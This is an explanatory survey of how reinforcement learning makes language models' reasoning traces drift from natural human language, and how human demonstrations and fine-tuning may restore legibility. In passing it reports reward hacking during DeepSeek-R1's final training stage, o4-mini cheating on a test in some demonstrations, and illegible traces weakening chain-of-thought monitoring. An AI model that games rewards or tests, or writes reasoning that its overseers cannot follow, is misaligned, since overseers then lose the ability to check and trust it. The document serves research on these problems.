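In the student project *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, small models rewarded for moving away from their starting distribution often solved the problem in clear English and then added hundreds of random or repeated tokens. These tokens reduced accuracy little or not at all. Without such a reward, however, most runs produced few abnormal outputs.

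Large drift doesn't always mean unreadable text either. Suppose a model always answers a given question with the same well-written solution, word for word. Its drift is infinite, because people write many different solutions and the model gives the others no probability. A model that never made mistakes would also have infinite drift, because people sometimes make them. Sullivan and Koller use this fact to prove a third theorem, about the downside of limiting drift. The model in the earlier example, which produces gibberish half the time, has a drift of only 0.69.

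DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a milder real example. According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent during its training, probably in part because the traces grew longer. "Wait" was almost absent in the early stages and surged after step 8,000. These words are readable and often introduce a useful check, but people don't use them this often when they write solutions.

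### RL's Razor

Experiments suggest that reinforcement learning is fairly conservative in practice. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that among the many policies that solve a task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the model it started from.

Suppose 30% of a model's attempts are correct and in plain language, 10% are correct but mix languages, and 60% are wrong. The simplest way to improve the model is to discard the wrong attempts and keep the others in the same proportions, which gives 75% plain and 25% mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this filtered distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original among all distributions that are always correct. Here the divergence is $\ln(1/0.4)$, or about 0.92. If every attempt were correct but mixed languages, the model would earn the same reward, but the divergence would be at least $\ln(1/0.1)$,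 or about 2.30.

Since reinforcement learning repeatedly samples from the current policy and shifts probability towards the successes, each step resembles this filtering. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the whole process converges to

$$\pi^{\dagger} = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $P^*$ contains the policies that are always right and $\Pi$ contains those the model can represent. The trained policy comes first in this divergence, so any text that the starting model would hardly ever write is very expensive. If the starting model writes readable English, the closest solution should contain very little gibberish.

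They tested the idea with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. The reward depended only on success, with no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with GRPO had moved much less from their starting point than those trained with SFT, and had lost less of their ability on unrelated benchmarks. On the chemistry questions, a simpler method that only reinforced the model's own correct attempts gave similar results to GRPO. A method that used both right and wrong examples from a fixed dataset behaved more like SFT. The models trained with GRPO therefore moved less because they learned from their own attempts, not because they were penalised for the wrong ones.

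These experiments measured distance from the starting model and performance on benchmarks, but not how natural the text was. The theorem also assumes that if a model can represent two policies, it can represent any blend of them, which neural networks are not guaranteed to do. The same parameters produce the answers to all questions, so a change that makes mixing more likely on one question can spread to the rest.

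Measurements of mixing during GRPO suggest that training went well beyond the nearest solution. At step 0, a quarter of the responses were mixed, and they scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.28 for the others. If these scores are treated as success rates, filtering out the failures would raise the share of mixed responses to about 34%. The actual share reached 100%. The estimate is rough, because it comes from a small sample and pools all the questions, but the gap is large.

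### Tasks that are new to the model

Even the nearest solution can be far from the starting model if that model rarely succeeds. According to Shenfeld and colleagues' formula, a model that answers a question correctly with probability $p$ has to move by at least $\ln(1/p)$ to answer it correctly every time. This minimum is about 0.5 for a model that succeeds 60% of the time and about 3.5 for one that succeeds 3% of the time.

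Sullivan and Koller expect little drift when a model can already solve a task some of the time, because RL's Razor favours the approach the model already has. In these cases, RLVR only makes the successful approach more frequent, which researchers call behaviour sharpening. Sullivan and Koller cite Yue and colleagues (2025) as evidence that much of RLVR works this way.

A model with no workable approach to a task has to find one by trying things it rarely does. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), whom Sullivan and Koller cite, found that models can develop new behaviour under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on tasks that are new to them. Sullivan and Koller regard unusual language as one such behaviour. They expect unusual language to arise as a side effect of the search for a solution when natural wording isn't rewarded.

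This hypothesis would explain why developers see the strangest traces in the most advanced models, which train on the hardest problems. It fits the table on language mixing less well. The model in that table already scored about 0.32 on average before GRPO began, so the task was hardly new to it, yet mixing rose to 100%. Sullivan and Koller could answer that mixing may not be real drift.

### The GSM8K experiment

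To test the hypothesis, Sullivan and Koller used GSM8K, a dataset of school maths word problems with written solutions. They chose three small models that had only been pretrained: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. School maths is easy for a leading model but hard for most models of this size, so it could stand in for a new and difficult task. They ran RLVR and SFT five times each on every model, with different random seeds, for a total of 30 runs. The RLVR runs used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with 64 or 128 attempts per question because the models rarely succeeded before this training.

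One detail helps in telling sharpening from new behaviour. The untrained models did not stop after answering, but went on to invent further questions and answer those. The verifier checked only the last answer, so a model could get the original question right and still receive no reward. Sullivan and Koller therefore counted separately how often the first answer was right:

| Model | Untrained, first answer right | Untrained, last answer right | After RLVR | After SFT |
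|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% |

The first two columns do not overlap, so they can be added. Qwen could already answer about 61% of the questions, and roughly two thirds of its improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma started at 8% and 3%, so they had to learn much more. If the hypothesis is right, Llama and Gemma should drift clearly and Qwen should drift little.

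Since nobody can compute the distance to human language, Sullivan and Koller measured legibility instead, with a design based partly on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They cut each trace off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three other small models, which had been trained to follow instructions, read each partial trace without seeing the question and guessed the answer it was heading for. A guess counted as correct if it matched the answer that the trained model went on to give, even if that answer was wrong. Sullivan and Koller then plotted the difference between RLVR and SFT at each cut-off and took the area under the curve. Negative values mean that the RLVR traces were harder to follow:

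| Readers | Checkpoints compared | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three outside models | most accurate | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Three outside models | equally accurate | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Other runs of the same kind | most accurate | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Other runs of the same kind | equally accurate | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

The outside readers' results match the prediction. The comparison at equal accuracy matters because SFT gave Llama and Gemma better scores than RLVR did, and a more accurate model might write clearer traces for that reason alone. Sullivan and Koller also checked that the models used their traces. When they replaced a trace with one of similar length from another question, the model's original answer became much less likely.

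The drift was mild. In one problem, Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25. The Llama model trained with SFT writes "25 - 2 = 23", while the one trained with RLVR writes "2 - 25 = 23". The second equation is false, but it gives the right answer and follows the word order of "2 fewer than 25". The same model writes "6 + 38 = 44" for "6 more than 38", so it may have learned to copy numbers in the order of the English phrase. Other RLVR traces are only stilted, with sentences such as "The number of Siobhan's jewels is 23." A person can follow all of this, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that none of it is close to the gibberish in some leading models' traces.

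The evidence for the novelty hypothesis is also thin, because only one of the three models was already good at the task. Qwen differs from the other two in its size and its pretraining data, and it was the only one that did better with RLVR than with SFT. Any of these differences could explain its result. Gemma also complicates the hypothesis, since it began with the lowest accuracy but drifted less than Llama. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to Gemma succeeding too rarely for RLVR to change it much. If they are right, drift should be greatest on tasks of intermediate difficulty, which are hard enough to require something new but not so hard that the model almost never receives a reward.

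The comparison is between RLVR and SFT, not a model before and after RLVR, so part of the difference may come from SFT on GSM8K's clear solutions, which could have made the SFT traces unusually easy to follow. The outside reader models had between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and might fail to follow reasoning that a person or a stronger model could. Sullivan and Koller plan to add more datasets.

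The lower half of the table shows how well separate training runs understood each other's traces. For Llama and Gemma, RLVR runs did worse than SFT runs. Sullivan and Koller infer that each RLVR run drifted in its own direction, in which case even a model trained on the same tasks might be a poor monitor. The figures fit this idea but don't establish it. RLVR traces may be confusing to every reader, and the gap between RLVR and SFT was smaller when runs of the same kind read each other's traces than when outside readers read them, although the two tests used different prompts and can't be compared closely. The SFT runs also had an advantage because they all learned from the same set of solutions.

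### The languages in the pretraining data

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* suggests a simpler explanation for the language mixing in R1-Zero. Its base model was pretrained mostly on Chinese and English, which may be why R1-Zero mixed these two languages when the reward did not depend on language.

If pretraining data were the whole explanation, mixing should be about as common before RLVR as after it. Li, Xin and colleagues counted how many responses to Chinese versions of the MATH500 problems contained some mixing:

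| Model | Training after pretraining | Responses with mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and human feedback | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | includes RLVR | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | includes RLVR | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and human feedback | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR only | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT and RLVR | 27.1% |

In the Qwen family, language mixing fell after SFT and human feedback and was much higher in the models trained with RLVR. R1-Zero had no SFT and no language reward, so it should have mixed languages the most, but it did not. Li, Xin and colleagues suspect this is because of their sampling method, which always chose the most probable next token. DeepSeek avoids this method for long traces because it found the results repetitive and unstable. Li, Xin and colleagues also accessed the DeepSeek models through OpenRouter, where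 Jose got his faulty R1 data, so the Qwen results are more trustworthy.

DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 without a language reward and measured how consistently the model kept to the intended language. Consistency declined gradually during training. The pretraining data were the same throughout, so they cannot explain the decline on their own.

Models seem to drift towards their dominant language. QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese prompts but in only 0.6% of those to English prompts, which suggests that English was its stronger language for reasoning. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* tested prompts in many languages and found that most led to reasoning mainly in English. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a paper on reasoning in Greek, cites earlier findings that GRPO-type training pulls a model's reasoning back towards its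 dominant language. In one small model, rewarding only accuracy reduced language consistency to zero.

Models thus seem to learn the languages in pretraining and mix them more after RLVR. Neither the Chinese text in the pretraining data nor a preference for English can explain a run of "illusions" in an English trace, or Llama's backwards subtraction.

### Pressure for short or long traces

Another possible cause is a limit on length. People leave out words and invent abbreviations when they take notes quickly, and a model trained to be brief might do the same. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes an attempt to produce this effect in a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 by rewarding it for answers close to a given number of tokens.

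The students found no compressed reasoning that was both effective and hard to read. In a short run with a budget of 10 tokens, the model still used about 270 and solved 86.5% of the problems. A longer run with a budget of 50 tokens taught the model to hit the target almost exactly, but its reasoning became empty. For a question about a race, it wrote that the runners' speeds "are known" and then gave a wrong answer. When the students lowered the budget gradually, responses shrank to about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the text stayed mostly legible. Larger models may be better at inventing a shorthand, so a token budget could still make their reasoning hard to read.

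Drift is more clearly linked to long traces, though length may not cause it. QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages slightly more often per token in longer responses. But its responses were also longer on harder problems, and it sometimes changed language completely when it was stuck, usually without finding the answer. Difficulty could therefore cause both the length and the switching. The student project rewarded length directly. With a budget of 500 tokens, its model sometimes padded its answer by making up a second problem, but the padding was in readable English.

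The nonsensical tokens that the students saw in accurate runs came mainly from a high sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks improbable tokens. They appeared at a temperature of 1.5, in some runs with an added reward for varied output, and largely disappeared at 1.3. At a high temperature, successful attempts contain many more random tokens, and GRPO reinforces them along with the rest of the attempt. Several of the same odd tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in runs with different seeds, so separate runs can drift in similar ways. The calculations between these tokens remained in plain English.

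## Which human demonstrations can teach natural output

Fine-tuning keeps a model close to human language only if the training data resemble human language. Real demonstrations cover only parts of it, so what a model can learn from people depends on which parts of their work were kept. For example, a set of bug fixes shows how programmers change faulty code but not how they found the fault, and a set of exam solutions omits whatever the writers crossed out.

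### Finished work

Finished work is the easiest kind of demonstration to collect, because people post so much of it online. Damani and colleagues took 22,000 Python bug fixes from RunBugRun, a collection of submissions to programming competitions. Each example has a problem statement, a faulty program, unit tests and a corrected version written by a person.

These examples mainly show how much a person leaves unchanged. If a programmer repairs a forty-line program by changing one comparison sign, the other thirty-nine lines are part of the demonstration too. The examples don't show how the programmer found the fault, including the inputs they tried and any wrong guesses. In their other experiments, Damani and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. For bug fixing, they started from a general instruction-following model because they wanted it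 to reason before writing code and the demonstrations contained no reasoning.

People write competition code quickly and rarely have to maintain it, so a model that imitates it may learn to make small changes without learning to write code that a colleague would enjoy reading.

For stories, Damani and colleagues used 25,000 replies from a Reddit collection in which users write stories based on ideas that others post. Together, these stories show how often people choose a certain tone, pace or genre. They leave out drafts and abandoned plots, but that matters less here because the story model writes no reasoning trace.

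Li and colleagues obtained demonstrations from published writing. They removed a section from a paper, then used the rest as the prompt and the missing section as the human answer. They did this with four sections from each of 561 papers, which produced 2,244 examples. They also cut books off in the middle of a scene, and took sections of Wikipedia articles with only the title and heading as the prompt. They used these examples to develop marking criteria for reinforcement learning, but the same pairs would also work for SFT.

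### Worked solutions and paid answers

Worked solutions contain some of the steps between question and answer. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports that GSM8K, the school maths dataset that Sullivan and Koller used, has 7,473 training problems with solutions written by people. MATH, a harder dataset of competition problems, has 7,500.

How much of the solver's thinking a step-by-step solution records depends on the problem. Somebody told that Aaron has 25 jewels and Siobhan has 2 fewer probably thinks little more than "25 - 2 = 23", so the written solution is a nearly complete record. For a competition problem, the solver may fill several pages with failed attempts and then write a half-page solution that leaves them out.

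To train general assistants, companies pay people to write answers to requests. The roughly ten thousand examples behind InstructGPT came mostly from such work. Crowd workers have also contributed to programming datasets, such as the roughly 1,000 Python problems in MBPP. Paid answers show a model how long a reply should be, how to address the user and what to explain, but not how the writer looked up a fact or chose between two ways of explaining it. The writers also follow a company's guidelines and answer questions that nobody asked them personally, so their prose may be more uniform than what they would write to a friend.

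In a dialogue dataset, it matters whether a person or a model wrote the replies. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) contains people's conversations with 20 language models, along with notes on what the people were thinking at the time. The dataset can help a model infer what users want, but it contains no examples of a person thinking through an answer, because the models wrote the replies.

### The missing thinking

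People publish their results but rarely the thinking behind them. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes web text as the compressed outcome of a much longer thought process. Developers can therefore use finished work to keep a model's final output natural, but usually not its reasoning trace. For instance, a developer with 22,000 human bug fixes still has no example of how a person would write down the search for a bug.

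Fine-tuning on answers alone may even make a model less likely to write a reasoning trace. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) tests whether changing the loss can prevent this in small reasoning models, and compares that change with adding traces from a teacher model. Either method might preserve the trace, but neither provides traces written by humans.

Psychologists can record thought by asking people to talk while they solve a problem. The method has become less popular because transcribing and annotating the recordings takes a lot of work, as Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*. They automated both steps and recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players combine numbers with arithmetic to reach 24. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) used a wider range of problems but only 18 participants,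 who also said their web searches aloud. Neither project set out to produce training data, and the recordings include only what people can put into words while they work.

For writing, version histories are a possible substitute. *Exploitation and exploration in text evolution* (2023) noted a lack of natural data on the writing process and used versioning software to follow texts from first words to finished piece. Such a history shows when a writer deleted a paragraph, but not why.

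Ruan and colleagues tried to reconstruct the missing thoughts by giving GPT-4o-mini mathematical web text and asking it to insert the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led to each passage. They then continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the expanded text. It solved 25.4% of the MATH problems, compared with 5.7% after training on the original text and 19.4% after training on step-by-step paraphrases. The inserted steps are evidently useful to a model, but they are GPT-4o-mini's guesses and read like a tidy textbook, so they can't show a model how people think on paper.

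### Whether human solutions hold a model back

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* objects that human solutions leave out reflection and verification, and that fine-tuning on them may therefore limit exploration. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen approaches that the model tries, and a model that has learned to write short, confident solutions may rarely go back to check a step.

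R1-Zero's success shows that a strong base model can do without human solutions. Showing that human solutions would have held it back would require training the same model with and without them.

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, tested human reasoning more directly. They asked volunteers, all former competitors in mathematics, to solve 50 competition-level problems and write down their thinking in great detail, without copying the style of reasoning models. The volunteers' solutions went through three revisions, each meant to make them more useful for training. Du and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each version and, for comparison, on 50 traces that the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview had written for the same problems. They tested the results on 256 problems from recent competitions, with 64 attempts per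 problem:

| Training examples | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human: detailed solutions | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human: marked stages, including "But wait..." | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human: simple special cases added | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human: steps in order of discovery | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| QwQ traces | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| QwQ traces without phrases like "but wait" | 18.7% | 33.2% |

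The human solutions gave very poor results. The same base model reached 5.4% without fine-tuning when its prompt included 20 of the QwQ traces.

These results support DeepSeek's view that human solutions are poor training data for reasoning, but give less support to its explanation. Adding visible reflection to the human solutions did not help, and removing the usual phrases of reflection from the QwQ traces did little harm. Du and colleagues noticed a different weakness. People usually write a solution after they have found it, and often state a conclusion before the steps that support it. A model might instead find that two angles of a triangle are equal, then that another two are, before concluding that the triangle is equilateral. The fourth version of the human solutions also put the steps before the conclusion, but did no better.

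The volunteers may have been unable to reconstruct their actual thoughts. A "But wait..." added to a finished solution is a staged mistake, and the human examples contained no solutions that really failed. Du and colleagues also suspect that the writers' styles differed too much for a model to learn from 50 examples. When they had a model edit the fourth version, average accuracy rose to between 7.8% and 10.0%, which they attribute to a more consistent structure.

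Chandra and colleagues suggest another explanation, that human solutions are too unlike what the model would write itself. They fine-tuned small models on either human solutions to MATH problems or solutions by a stronger model. With the human solutions, Gemma-2-2B reached at most 17% accuracy and Llama-3.1-8B at most 19%. With the model-written ones, both reached 23%. Even model-written solutions with wrong final answers could work better than correct human ones. The human solutions had a higher loss at the start of training, meaning the models assigned them lower probability. Accuracy improved when a model paraphrased the human solutions.

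Human solutions are harder for a model to learn from because their wording is unfamiliar to it, but the model needs to learn that wording to write more like a person. Paraphrasing these solutions with a model may improve accuracy but remove the human style. Neither Du and colleagues nor Chandra and colleagues measured how natural the trained models' writing was.

Training on human solutions can also work better than exploration. In Sullivan and Koller's GSM8K experiment, SFT beat RLVR for Llama and Gemma, which had few successes of their own to learn from, but not for Qwen. DeepSeek's argument is therefore most convincing for strong base models working on hard problems.

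### Human wording for a model's reasoning

For DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek had people reword reasoning that R1-Zero had already produced instead of writing it from scratch. The reworded reasoning became the "cold-start" data, a small dataset for a round of SFT before reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek had R1-Zero attempt each of several thousand reasoning problems multiple times. It kept only readable attempts with correct answers, using automatic rules to remove repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek then prompted a language model with these before-and-after pairs as examples so that it could rewrite more traces in the same way. People checked all the model's rewrites for quality and consistency.

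DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, refined the reasoning and translated it into the language of the question where necessary. R1-Zero's final output gave only the answer, so DeepSeek-V3 also wrote a short, readable solution from each trace and was instructed not to add new steps. For trivial problems such as 1 + 1, it wrote the whole response, including the trace, to keep the examples short.

People therefore set the style and did the final check, while R1-Zero supplied most of the reasoning. Models probably wrote most of the finished dataset's text too. DeepSeek's description of the process omits the number of traces that annotators rewrote by hand, so nobody outside the company can calculate the human share.

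DeepSeek also chose this style because users find it more engaging. It wanted traces that start by making sense of the problem, include reflection and verification, and use the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek acknowledges that this may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and says the vivid style mainly reflects its own engineering. A trace that sounds like a person thinking aloud is therefore not evidence that the model reasons as people do.

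Rewriting the reasoning risks losing something useful. DeepSeek itself suggests that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond what people would think of. An annotator who removes a detour that looks pointless might remove a step that the model needs, and a readability check would not reveal the loss.

### How many examples, and who selects them

According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), the structure and quality of reasoning data seem to matter more than the amount, and adding more data can reduce performance. Du and colleagues raised average accuracy to 17.1% with only 20 QwQ traces. Five solutions to each of 10 problems worked about as well as one solution to each of 50.

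These findings are about accuracy, and a small dataset may be less adequate for variety. If one human story in ten opens with a reflection, a random sample of 20 stories has a 12% chance of containing none, and a model trained on that sample would have no examples of such openings to learn from. With 25,000 stories, rare choices are almost certain to appear. Li and colleagues, however, needed only eight papers to develop their marking criteria, because the judge model had already learned a great deal about writing and only had to learn what to reward.

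Someone also has to decide which human work is worth imitating. Damani and colleagues ranked the Reddit stories by comment score and kept the high-scoring ones. This is easy to do, but the score depends on the tastes of Reddit's readers and on how many people saw a story. The model also learns to imitate the stories that forum likes, which may be less varied than the stories people write.

Li and colleagues relied more on expert recognition. To develop their criteria, they chose books by authors with honours such as Pulitzer and Nobel prizes, and for Wikipedia they used articles that the site's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured". Because a model may have memorised famous texts, they preferred less popular works and dropped any example for which a model could reproduce at least 20 consecutive words of the original.

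Li and colleagues also used their learned criteria to compare papers of different quality with GPT-5.6's writing. Well-written human papers scored 1.39 points higher than the model's writing on average, medium-quality ones 0.95 higher and poor ones only 0.37 higher. This suggests that weak human writing gives a model little to learn from, but it isn't independent evidence, since they had chosen the criteria to favour good human papers. A clumsy paper by a person is still natural, so whether it belongs in the dataset depends on whether the developer wants the model to write like people in general or like good writers.

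### Model-written text in human datasets

Choosing good examples does not help much if people did not write them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. The share was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, possibly because they were better at spotting such answers. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

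These figures measure how many researchers noticed the problem, not how many answers were contaminated. Velutharambath and colleagues cite an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) that 30–40% of crowd workers relied on language models for writing tasks. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 34% of participants on the platform Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions. The rate surely depends on the task and the pay, but even a much lower rate would matter for a dataset meant to teach human style.

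Removing such answers is difficult. The researchers who had noticed them mostly looked for an AI-like style and suspiciously fast responses, and only five of the 44 used automatic detectors, which are unreliable. Some researchers kept the answers in their data and treated them like any others. Filtering by style can also remove people who write smooth, well-organised prose themselves. Workers who edit a model's draft are even harder to detect. Blocking copy and paste makes cheating more laborious, but a worker can still retype a model's answer.

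Some datasets are openly model-written. *Right in the Right Way* has "Human Demonstrations" in its title, but OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations for one of its three experiments, an arithmetic puzzle, and cheated on the test in a tenth of them.

Choosing demonstrations written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a simple way to ensure that nobody used it to write them. The public-domain books that Li and colleagues used meet this condition. But most such books are about a century old, and a model that learned its style only from them would sound human but rather old-fashioned.

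## Fine-tuning on demonstrations before and between rounds of reinforcement learning

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to fine-tune a model on them and then start reinforcement learning from the result. Developers still use this order in 2026. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two RLVR runs, one for an ordinary instruction-following model and one for a reasoning model, each starting from its own fine-tuned checkpoint. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single RLVR stage after fine-tuning, with tasks ranging from mathematics to office work. DeepSeek-R1 is a more useful case because DeepSeek went through both steps twice and published scores after every stage.

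### The four stages of DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its traces were hard to read, and it was weak at writing and general questions because its training had covered only reasoning tasks. For R1, DeepSeek went back to the same pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it in four stages:

| Stage | Training material | What it was meant to repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start (SFT) | Thousands of reasoning traces, mostly R1-Zero's in reworded form | Unreadable traces and mixed languages | Dev1 |
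| Reasoning RL | Problems with checkable answers | Reasoning weaker than R1-Zero's | Dev2 |
| Second SFT | 804,745 filtered samples | Remaining messy traces, weak writing and general skills | Dev3 |
| Final RL | Reasoning problems and general requests | Helpfulness and safety | R1 |

During both rounds of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping its trace in one language.

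For the second SFT stage, Dev2 answered each reasoning prompt several times and DeepSeek kept only correct responses. It also discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, because the output was still "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read" after the cold start and the language reward. Mathematics and code make up three quarters of the resulting dataset, so models wrote most of the text meant to make R1 more readable. Most of the rest covers writing, factual questions and other general tasks, partly reused from DeepSeek-V3's training data. DeepSeek-V3 wrote reasoning traces for some of these tasks, and people checked them for accuracy.

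Both SFT stages started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, so DeepSeek did not continue training Dev2 on these samples. Dev2 could pass on its habits only through the text that survived the filter. If Dev2 sometimes switched to Chinese halfway through a proof, the filter kept those proofs out of Dev3's training data. A habit that the filter missed, such as an odd use of a familiar word, would have passed into Dev3. Creating the SFT data took only about 5,000 GPU hours, compared with 101,000 for training R1-Zero.

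The final stage lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used the reward from its model of human preferences only in the last 400, because longer training with it led to reward hacking. In one run, the preference score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek also lowered the sampling temperature for this stage, since higher settings produced incoherent text. Traces still mixed languages even after fine-tuning on filtered data, especially when the prompts were in several languages.

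### Where accuracy fell and where it recovered

*DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for R1-Zero and for the model after each stage. The first five rows below test reasoning and the last three test how well the model follows instructions and satisfies users:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (American maths competition) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
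| CNMO 2024 (Chinese maths competition) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (judged by a model) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (judged by a model) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

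Dev1 scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME and 30 points lower on CNMO, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the cold-start dataset. However, Dev1 was trained from the pretrained model rather than from R1-Zero, and the pretrained model solved only 15.6% of the AIME problems when R1-Zero's training began. A few thousand examples thus gave Dev1 about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero made over 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. Dev1 was also better than R1-Zero at programming, solving 73% of LiveCodeBench problems of medium difficulty, compared with 59%.

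Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the drop in AIME score, and the finished R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on that test. It remained about 9 points behind on CNMO and 4 on GPQA. The more readable style may have reduced its reasoning ability somewhat, as DeepSeek had feared. But R1 also had much less training than R1-Zero, at 41,000 GPU hours, and this alone could explain these gaps.

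It is equally hard to say how much of the improvement came from the demonstrations. R1-Zero's final output gave only the answer, while the cold-start examples included a written solution. A judge comparing two responses would probably prefer the one with the solution even if the reasoning traces were identical, so the jump in AlpacaEval and ArenaHard scores from R1-Zero to Dev1 is weak evidence about the style of the trace. Between Dev2 and Dev3, DeepSeek changed the starting model, the amount of data and the range of tasks together, though it credits a large gain on a code-editing benchmark to the added software engineering examples. After the cold start, the biggest gains on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard came in the last stage, when DeepSeek added the preference rewards.

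The cold start was originally added so that people could follow the trace, but none of these benchmarks measures whether they can. Isolating its effect would require training the same model with and without the cold start, changing nothing else, and having people read the traces.

### Why fine-tuning changes style quickly

Nearly every token of a demonstration teaches the model something about style, while only a few may determine whether the solution is right. If a 500-token solution is in English, in the first person and in short paragraphs, most of its 500 terms in the SFT loss push the model towards that style to some degree. A model also tends to keep the style it starts with, because it chooses each token based on the previous ones. A trace that starts with "Okay, I need to" will probably continue in the same voice.

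Damani and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their fine-tuned model's repairs are small but often faulty. Each human bug fix shows how little of the code the programmer changed, but leaves implicit why the change works.

Results also depend on the base model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports that the same recipe, applied to four checkpoints, gave scores for control over the language of the trace of 62.5 and 44.8 in two of them and 0 in the other two.

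### How small errors compound

In SFT, the model always predicts the next token of a text that somebody else wrote correctly so far. For a demonstration $y^*$, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1})$$

When the model generates text, its own tokens replace $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}$. After one odd token, it has to continue from text unlike its training examples, which makes another odd token more likely. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

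The longer a text is, the more likely the model is to drift away from the kind of text it was trained on. Suppose that it has a probability $\varepsilon$ of drifting away at each token, and that it never returns. The probability that it has not drifted after $n$ tokens is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is 90% after 100 tokens, 37% after 1,000 and less than 1% after 5,000. When $\varepsilon T$ is small, the expected number of tokens written after the model has drifted in a text of length $T$ is about $\varepsilon T^2/2$, so a text twice as long contains about four times as many.

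Damani and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,000 human stories. The fine-tuned model's stories superficially resembled human ones but lost coherence and got stuck in loops. A model judge rated them above human stories less often than it did the original model's stories. Their mix of tones, genres and other features was also further from the human mix than the original model's.

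But the calculation is too pessimistic for some long texts. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on its 800,000 samples, which average more than 5,000 tokens, and used no reinforcement learning. The model solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, while the same base model reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model must have been able to recover from many of its mistakes. The traces often include checks and corrections of earlier steps, so training on them probably taught it how to recover. Finished human work rarely contains such corrections, so a model trained only on finished work may be less able to recover from mistakes.

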